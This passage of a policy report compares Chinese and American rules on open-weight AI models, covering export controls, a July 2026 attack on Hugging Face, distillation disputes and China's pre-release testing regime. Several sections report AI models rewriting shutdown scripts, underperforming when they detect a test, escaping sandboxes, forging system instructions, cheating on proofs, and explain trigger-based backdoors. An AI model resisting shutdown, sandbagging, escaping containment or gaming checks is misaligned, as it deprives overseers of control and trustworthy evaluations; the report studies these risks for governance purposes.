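These views are compatible. Webster describes a government without a settled limit, and Schaefer describes an event that would force it to choose one quickly. Beijing's response would depend heavily on the kind of incident. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the attacking models were American and a Chinese model helped the victim, so Beijing had little reason to restrict its own developers. An attack on a Chinese bank with a modified version of Kimi would give it a stronger reason, though it could still only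 stop future releases.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect business conditions to matter more. They think restrictions will become attractive once the industry has shrunk to a handful of companies that Beijing can coordinate, foreign developers have become too dependent on Chinese cloud services to leave, and open models from other countries are keeping American prices down without China's help. They expect that Beijing will probably start restricting releases gradually around late 2028, perhaps by making companies wait six months after a model appears online before publishing its weights.

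That forecast already looks rather late, since Beijing proposed its export controls in October 2026, when by the same account only the first of those conditions was well under way. Security concerns may be moving the government sooner than business conditions would. However, Concordia AI said in the headline of its briefing that the proposal was "not the end of open weight".

### Do open models help defenders or attackers?

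The July attack is also the best example of open weights making someone safer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the attacker got in through a malicious data set, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

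Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says that analysing the log with AI took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data on its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) linked the attack to its own models. Keeping their weights private hadn't prevented the attack, and the safeguards on closed models had hindered Hugging Face.

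Hugging Face has a business interest in this episode because it hosts open-weight models, but it drew a modest lesson. It advised defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by checking security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted version. They would find it harder to reassure a victim who doesn't want to send stolen passwords to another company.

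Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Such findings are useful, but by the time outsiders make them, the weights are already public.

Nor can anyone assume that the developer tested a model's safety before releasing it. When DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety testing, an omission that Transformer criticized in *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and knew of few cases in which DeepSeek's models had contributed to serious harm. But the models have become much better at hacking in the year since.

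The main objection is that attackers want what Hugging Face wanted, a capable model they can run on their own machines, as Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* notes, citing Bloomberg. Attackers can also choose when to strike, while defenders have to find and fix weaknesses across everything they run. A model that helps both sides equally could therefore leave defenders worse off, especially smaller organisations without a security team.

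But attackers and defenders don't always need the same skills. Reconstructing an attack from a log is different from finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, so a developer can try to release a model that is good at the first task but weaker at the second. Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the model remained very good at hacking.

The Hugging Face case is a much stronger argument for publishing capable models some way behind the frontier than for publishing the strongest ones. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it trailed the best American models by several months.

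## Do American officials and developers favour open weights?

Most American officials and AI companies say they favour open weights, at least for American models. They disagree about whether Americans should keep using Chinese ones and whether the strongest open models should have to pass safety tests before release. Even Senator Tom Cotton, who wants government contractors to stop using Chinese models, wants more American open models to replace them.

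### The government's support

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that leading ones should therefore be American. This argument is mostly about influence abroad, which is also one of Beijing's main reasons for favouring open models. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly.

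Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI talks with China, told Congress on 15 September 2026 that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He expected people to eventually stop using Chinese models if they had good American ones. He also wanted to keep the largest American companies from writing the rules to suit themselves. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

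### Who publishes and who doesn't

American companies publish open-weight models, but mostly not their best. These models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, and several from Nvidia. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, found in November 2025 that about 20 American labs were releasing high-quality ones, roughly as many as in China. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, so they had much less impact. Sharma (2026) says in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that American labs treat open models "as a side project".

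In July 2026, Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He objects to publishing models that do have dangerous capabilities, since developers can't monitor or withdraw them afterwards, and he worries especially about biology. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population against it would take years even if all went well. The industry letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is fairly convincing for software, where defenders can use the model to find and patch flaws, but much less so for disease.

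Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This would probably be harder on open models. A closed model can pass with the help of its developer's filters, but a sensible tester would assume that some users of an open model will run it without them. That is the right result if the danger is real, but a company that publishes its best weights could reasonably see universal testing as a ban on some of its products. Amodei thinks open models might become safer with new training methods, and he wants tests to settle how risky they are.

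His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights make no difference to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company secretly trains for the army. He wants to prevent this with tighter limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

### The distillation dispute

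In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less computing power than teaching a model the same skills from scratch. Developers routinely do it with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American closed models against the owners' wishes.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of putting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen ordinary customer could easily reach. Chan (2026) points out in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that it is hard to separate large distillation campaigns from legitimate use, and this low average helps explain why.

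Congress and the White House took up the complaint in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities mainly based in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to The Next Web, the memo was only a policy statement, in which he told federal departments to share intelligence with American developers but announced no sanctions.

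On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and of using servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Researchers quickly questioned the distillation claim. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable returned to public access. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that distillation alone couldn't have produced a model like K3 in that time.

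Lambert's objection works well against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable, but less well against the idea that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training. Fable was also briefly available in June, before a government order suspended it, so Moonshot had slightly more time than the dates suggest. Chan thinks distillation is a real problem, but that K3 is too close to the best American models for distillation to be the whole explanation.

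On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

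The agencies' figures don't clearly support this. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the copied answers would be a small part of the training data. They could still matter a lot, because a fairly small number of good examples late in training can improve a model's reasoning or coding. Amodei's claim is easier to believe: distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but can't take them past it.

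China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. In a statement quoted at length in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry said some American companies were abusing their market dominance by putting broad geographic restrictions and other "unfair terms" in their user agreements, and that the allegations seemed meant to justify those terms. It also said that American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies.

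The comparison with American companies is only partly fair. A developer that publishes its weights invites others to use them, while Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China, which would have to disguise themselves to get access. But some Western critics also see a double standard. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that AI developers have been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, which makes it awkward for them to complain that others take their outputs without permission.

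### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

After K3, the argument widened from how Chinese companies train their models to whether Americans should use them. On 21 July Bessent said that the administration supported open-source models but could impose sanctions for theft. He also raised the possibility of requiring companies to tell customers when they use a Chinese model, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*.

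Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces would suggest that the Chinese models were trained partly on text generated by American models, but they wouldn't by themselves prove a deliberate campaign, because the internet contains a lot of that text.

By early September, according to Sharma, the administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. It was also said to be considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Listing Moonshot wouldn't stop anyone from downloading Kimi. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Liability for hosting would have a much larger effect, because many businesses use open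 models through an American cloud provider.

The US government seems never to have been close to banning Chinese models outright. Senior officials discussed the models on 20 July but did not seriously consider a ban, according to Politico's sources, cited in Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. Sharma thinks a ban on downloads might be unlawful. She notes that Congress has so far acted only through the government's own purchasing, as when it ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

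Congress may go further. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes an investigation by two House committees into the national security and cybersecurity risks of Chinese models. He also reports that the State Department has told American embassies to publicise the dangers. Two days before Moonshot announced K3, he already expected a ban unless policy changed.

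On 29 July, Cotton (2026) asked the Commerce Department to support a ban on Chinese models for all government contractors. He cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure may have started as a guess, since MacCarthy quotes a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying there was an "80% chance" that start-ups were using a Chinese model. But Chinese models are certainly widely used. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash, the coding tool Cursor and the legal services firm Harvey among the companies that use them.

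### The letters against restrictions

Many of the companies that depend on these models objected. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 start-ups and small technology companies, asked the administration not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, calling such a restriction a "tax on intelligence". Suhail Doshi, one of its members, said that a ban would immediately shut down hundreds of companies and would be "great for Anthropic". His estimate is probably too high, since many of those companies could switch to American open models, though this might be expensive.

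The start-ups accepted some limits in their principles, which are listed in Exame's *Imposto sobre IA* (2026). They said American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough. Agencies could set stricter rules for government systems or critical infrastructure that use models from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. But the start-ups said hosting or fine-tuning public weights in the United States shouldn't by itself trigger those rules.

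Two days later, larger companies published their own letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google and Amazon, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI signed after the original group, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

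The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to use targeted measures against unlawful copying. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Unlike the start-ups' letter, the text doesn't mention China, so a company could sign it and still support limits on Chinese models. It also doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything, so OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing.

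Five Democratic senators criticised the administration on different grounds. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they argued that sudden restrictions on American closed models, such as the June order that made Anthropic switch off its newest ones, encourage customers to adopt Chinese open weights. They still supported oversight and wanted Congress to set clear rules for frontier models.

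Chinese state media welcomed the start-ups' letter. In August, People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) described it as a vote of confidence in China's open-source ecosystem. The start-ups had asked for access to foreign models, but they had also asked for world-class American ones, which would take customers away from China.

### Four separate objections

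American critics of Chinese models often raise several objections at once, though each calls for a different remedy.

| Objection | Does it apply to a model run on the user's own machines? | Does it apply equally to an American open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can misuse the model | Yes | Yes, if the model is as capable |
| The model has hidden flaws or censors its answers | Yes | Only partly |
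| Data reaches Beijing | Not normally | No |
| American developers lose revenue | Yes | Yes for closed-model companies, less for the country |

The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, not on which country it comes from. Amodei agrees and adds that a ban on use by American businesses wouldn't help, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Chinese models often refuse fewer requests, but attackers can remove the refusals from American open models too. The only policies that address this objection are those that affect what developers publish.

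Hidden flaws are a better reason to treat Chinese models differently. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or kind of user triggers it to write insecure code. The user would download this backdoor with the weights, and a test without the trigger would probably miss it. Cotton says auditing gives only limited assurance, and cites a report from Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users.

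Even if that is right, worse code doesn't prove that anyone planted a flaw. Sharma notes that after years of similar fears about equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, there is still no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. An American developer could also hide a flaw, but Beijing would have much less power to make it do so. Censorship is easier to find than a backdoor, because a user can ask the model about forbidden subjects. If the model avoids them, the user can retrain it. Censorship matters a lot for a news service but hardly at all for a program that sorts invoices.

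The data objection is strongest against Chinese apps and APIs, which send users' questions to the provider. Weights can't send data by themselves. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers keeps its patients' records in-house, and one that uses Qwen through an American cloud company trusts that company with them. But an AI agent with internet access could in principle send files out if someone had trained it to. That would be a hidden flaw again, and the remedy is to restrict what the agent can reach. Chinese authorities have similar worries about American closed models. According to MacCarthy, they have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

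American AI companies do lose revenue to Chinese models. Chan says these models offer something like 90% of the capabilities of American ones for a fraction of the cost, which threatens companies that are counting on fees to pay for their data centres. A good American open model would also take sales from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States would lose less, because the model's developer might earn money from support or cloud services, and Nvidia would sell chips either way. MacCarthy compares protecting American AI companies to the high tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of the country. Such protection may be defensible as industrial policy, but it has little to do with safety.

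A ban limited to government systems and critical infrastructure fits the worry about hidden flaws fairly well, but a ban on all commercial use would mainly protect American revenue and do almost nothing to reduce misuse.

Sharma worries more about dependence than about any of these issues, because countries that build on Chinese models will want the next version and may find it harder to switch as their engineers and tools adapt. Running a model locally protects them only until it becomes outdated. An American open model would create the same dependence on an American company, which is roughly what the White House hoped for in its Action Plan.

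### Where the two countries differ

Both governments support open weights in principle, and each wants other countries to build on its own country's models. The US government treats the spread of Chinese models as a security problem and distillation from closed American models as theft. The Chinese government offers Chinese models to everyone, including Americans, and calls distillation normal. The developers differ more in practice, because the leading Chinese start-ups usually publish the weights of their strongest models and the leading American companies don't, even when they praise open weights.

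American companies' positions on open models depend largely on what they sell. Open models suit Nvidia, cloud companies and start-ups that want cheap AI, while Anthropic has the opposite interest. But OpenAI has much the same interest as Anthropic and still signed the industry letter, so commercial interests don't fully explain these positions. Nor does the strength of Amodei's argument about biology depend on Anthropic's interests. The administration is trying to encourage open models while punishing the companies that make many of the best ones.

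In China, researchers and sales staff within the companies disagree over open weights, as do developers and the legal scholars who favour tiered limits. Americans who want restrictions mostly aim to keep Chinese models out of American systems, while the Chinese proposals would stop the export of China's own strongest models.

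## What must a model pass before release in China?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The test mostly covers the chatbot's answers on politics, discrimination, privacy and similar subjects. It doesn't measure whether the model could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. A company that only publishes a model's weights, or only uses the model internally, doesn't appear to need to file.

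### Who has to file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes a general-purpose chatbot that anyone can ask about the news.

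The Measures exempt companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. A developer can therefore use a new model internally for months to write code and do research before it has to file. If the developer loses control of the model during that time, the filing will come too late to prevent it.

Publishing weights also seems to fall outside the duty. The Measures regulate services, and the national standard for testing them defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, an API or something similar. Posting weights on Hugging Face doesn't fit that definition. Anyone who uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China has to comply, and a developer has to file its own chatbot, but nothing obvious in the Measures stops the developer from publishing the weights first.

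The standard covers models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone, but it assumes that the provider remains in contact with the device. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must screen the model's output, keep safety logs and receive updates. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without any of these measures.

### From test to filing

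The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer checks its training data and keeps records of where the data came from.
2. It writes banks of test questions and assesses its own model, or pays an outside body to do so.
3. It applies to the CAC, normally through the provincial office, with its assessment and supporting documents.
4. Regulators review the application and can test the model themselves.
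5. After launch, the developer monitors the service and assesses it again after any important update.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which works under the CAC, described the same three layers of checking in a report by the state media outlet 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026): companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine some of them. The developer does most of the work. Its documents must show how it chose its data, how it instructed the people who label that data, which words it blocks, what it asked the model, and what it tells users.

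The rules give the CAC few written grounds for refusing a model. Article 17 refers developers to the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which the regulator accepts a complete application within 30 working days and turns down an incomplete one. Those rules contain no criteria for deciding that a model is too dangerous. In practice the filing works more like a licence, because a company can't lawfully launch without it and the regulator can keep asking for more. The CAC can also order a provider to fix a service that is already running, or suspend it.

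Beijing has been willing to make companies wait to release models. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing the Measures, then released several major products once they took effect. Schaefer sees the willingness to slow releases as one sign that Beijing views AI as a decade-long contest. But the 2023 delay happened because the rules weren't finished, so it doesn't show that the CAC would block a particular model because of its capabilities.

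### The questions and the pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the test. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that already contained a keyword list and two kinds of question bank. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the earlier document.

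The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, so it isn't law by itself. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble showing that its assessment was adequate. Its American translators think it is unclear how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

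The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A developer's main question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
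| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the developer decides how to spread the other 870. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. An assessor then draws samples and applies these marks:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
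|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
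| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

For the main questions, the assessor looks at the model's output before any outside filter has changed it, so a developer can't pass that part of the test by adding a good filter to a model that gives bad answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a start-up wants to file a text chatbot and has written the smallest permitted question banks. A reviewer reads the answers to 1,000 of the main questions and finds 80 with prohibited content, so 92% are acceptable. Software checks 1,000 answers and flags 95, so 90.5% are acceptable. The model passes both checks.

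It then refuses 287 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 95.7%, which is also enough. But it refuses 18 of the 300 that it should answer, or 6%, which is over the 5% limit. A model must meet every mark in this part of the assessment, so this one fails.

The start-up adjusts the model to refuse less often and tests it again. The model now refuses only 12 of the harmless questions, or 4%, but it also refuses only 282 of the harmful ones, or 94%. That is too few, so it fails again. The start-up has to train the model to tell similar questions apart, such as one about the history of a minority region and one that asks it to argue for the region's independence.

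That is hard partly because the harmless questions must cover 13 subjects, nine of which concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes. To pass, a model has to give acceptable answers rather than change the subject whenever somebody mentions politics.

### How political is the test?

At least 850 of the 2,000 main questions, or 42.5%, must concern socialist core values or discrimination. The share rises to 86% if the developer uses all its spare questions on those two groups of risks. The list of blocked words must contain at least 10,000 entries, and only those two groups have their own minimums within it.

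The eight risks under "socialist core values", however, include terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful falsehoods, which companies in most countries also try to keep out of their chatbots. Three are directly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. A developer could meet the minimum for those three with 150 questions, or 7.5% of the main bank. Political control is clearly one of the test's main purposes, but it would be wrong to call the whole test censorship.

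### Are dangerous capabilities tested?

The 31 risks do not include the ability to carry out a cyberattack, help make a weapon or escape human control. Some test questions will come close, since the list includes "promotion of terrorism or extremism" and a developer could reasonably test for that by asking how to make a bomb. But a model passes such a question by refusing to answer, which is little reassurance if its weights are public, because others can then train it to stop refusing.

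A model can also score well despite a serious weakness in one area, because the standard has no separate pass mark for each risk. Suppose a model failed every question about terrorism and answered everything else perfectly. The standard requires only 50 of the 2,000 main questions to cover terrorism, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 25. The model would score around 97.5%, and at worst 95%. On the questions it should refuse, it would get an average of about 12 out of 300 wrong, or 4%, so it would usually pass that part too. A human reviewer would presumably notice and object.

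An average score is a poor measure of a chatbot's help with biological weapons, because one useful answer might be enough to cause harm. Averages are a sensible way to grade qualities such as politeness.

The standard does require developers to check regularly for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs. These measures protect the model and its users from attackers, but they don't show what an attacker could do with the model.

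### Framework 2.0 and Framework 3.0

Chinese regulators raise concerns about dangerous capabilities in another set of documents. TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the third version under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies.

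Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It covered flaws that spread from a published model to everything people build on it, and the danger that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" It proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns more directly that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't update every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their developers set the rules alone and outsiders find the models hard to audit.

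Version 2.0 warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. Version 3.0 calls for work on agreed rules for AI's catastrophic risks. In a Korean commentary, Ma reads version 3.0 as covering all the disaster risks that Americans discuss and many they don't, such as "cognitive warfare" and threats to ideological security. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software.

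The treatment of loss of control has changed most across the versions, from a distant scenario to reported incidents. The Standard reports that version 1.0, in 2024, said future AI might copy itself and seek power, and that version 2.0 added the risk of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Version 2.0 also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Version 3.0 cites reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed poorly when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behavior makes safety tests less reliable. The preface also says that AI's ability to improve itself could outrun human foresight and control, and calls for vigilance.

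These warnings are fairly close to what American developers say. The obligations are much weaker.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding on public services |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but supports the filing |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Not binding |
| National standard on AI agent safety | Will be mandatory; still in drafting as of September 2026 |

China could quickly turn some of the guidance into rules. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and that the ones on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. In May 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The same month, the CAC and two other agencies told developers of AI agents to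 get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior.

Binding law has moved more slowly. Since the generative AI rules came out, the CAC has preferred to work through the standards committee TC260 instead of quickly issuing more rules, according to Geopolitechs. China's 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as mainly a policy signal that gave developers no new duties.

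### Z.ai tests GLM-5.3 itself

China has no official test for dangerous capabilities, so the decision to release a model is largely up to its developer. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI covered in its briefing of 10 September 2026, is the best Chinese example of a company taking that decision seriously.

The filing rules did not require Z.ai to give access to security firms first, then to API customers, and to publish the weights last. Z.ai would have needed a filing to open an API to the Chinese public, but that filing would have tested the model's answers, not the hacking that the security firms were looking at. Publishing the weights, the only irreversible stage, had the least legal oversight.

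Staging the release gave defenders some time with the model before attackers could run it privately. It also gave Z.ai two chances to change its mind. Outsiders would mainly want to know whether it would have done so, but the company isn't known to have named a result that would have made it keep the weights private. Without one, a staged release is useful preparation but not really a test that a model can fail.

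Later results, such as those from Irregular's simulated attacks, show what a pre-release review might have considered. In late September, after GLM-5.3's weights were public, Alibaba's AI division compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, though Qwen3.8 made such attempts too. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, and Colville notes that the researchers didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

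Z.ai also kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that all of them were already known. It later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules control how companies and researchers disclose such flaws, so even a developer that wants to be open needs the government's permission.

### Could the filing be extended?

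One optimistic view is that China already has most of what it needs. The CAC has a mandatory procedure, staff to run it and a standard that calls for developers to update their questions every month. Adding a section on biology or hacking to the standard wouldn't require a new law. Many of the companies that would have to comply already sit on the committees that write the standards, so the change shouldn't surprise them.

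This is right about the paperwork. Adding questions is easy, and the CAC could probably do it within months.

Measuring a capability, though, takes more than asking a model questions and checking its answers against a list of prohibited subjects. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to build one, give the model tools and let it try for hours. To find out how much it helps with biology, specialists have to work with it and judge the results. If the model is open, testers should also retrain it to remove its refusals.

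Even if the test were extended and worked well, it would apply only to public services in China unless the CAC also required developers to file when they publish weights. China's proposed export controls might close part of that gap by adding a check before certain models leave the country, but internal use would still be exempt.

### Can China detect a dangerous model?

The pessimistic view is that China has no reliable way to recognise a dangerous model before release. Some of the evidence comes from the regulator, the CAC. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at its data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails, 央广网 reported. These are easier to test than a model's ability to design a pathogen, so if such tests aren't yet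 routine, the harder ones probably aren't either.

Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test from that period gives their view some support, since its reassuring result soon became outdated.

But CAICT's tests of coding models and Concordia AI's risk monitor show that China does have people who can do this work. No developer had to pass either before releasing a model, so the pessimists are right about the official procedure, but they are too harsh on Chinese evaluators in general.

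Other countries have this problem too. A model that detects a test and underperforms can also fool American evaluators, and American testing has its own gaps. Reliable testing is a high standard, and probably no government meets it yet.

The optimists and the pessimists can both be right, because China could require a dangerous-capability test sooner than most countries but doesn't have a good enough test to require. The agent standard will be an early sign of which problem is more serious. It would be a real change if the final text required testers to let an agent act freely in a simulated network and set a result that blocks release. A standard that mostly required documents and emergency plans would look more like the existing filing.

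Some Chinese experts want a much stricter rule for the most advanced systems. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, argued on 30 September in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until it is guaranteed to be controllable. Colville reads the article as a sign that the party may be taking international ideas about catastrophic risk more seriously. Zeng's proposal would conflict with the plans of companies such as Z.ai, whose founder has said that superintelligence is its goal.

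### After an incident

Since 2025, China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures have required organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their recent incidents without such a duty.

TC260 has also issued practice guidelines to help organisations classify AI security incidents, grade their severity and respond to them, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

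Chinese companies disclose some problems in their technical papers. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early training because more capable agents explore more aggressively. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all described agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek disclosed the most, reporting that its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems and reached GitHub after the company had blocked other routes. MiniMax has described models that cheat on mathematical proofs but hasn't said whether any tried to leave a sandbox.

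None of these papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another organisation, and Colville says no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either. The Standard reports that Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AISI in August, but that doesn't necessarily contradict him, because the sandbox may have been badly configured.

The absence of reported incidents in China is fairly weak reassurance. The public first heard about the July attack on Hugging Face from the company itself, and OpenAI published its own account afterwards. In China, the developer and the victim would both have to tell the authorities, and either might then decide it was unwise to tell anyone else. Colville notes that public information about emergencies of all kinds has declined under Xi. If a Chinese AI agent did something similar to a Chinese company, Beijing would probably know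 within days, but foreign governments might never find out.

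## What must a model pass before release in the United States?

No federal law requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. The leading companies test their models under their own rules and let government evaluators test them by agreement, and California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess the risks. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale, so developers have reason not to treat the voluntary arrangements as entirely optional.

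### Testing by agreement

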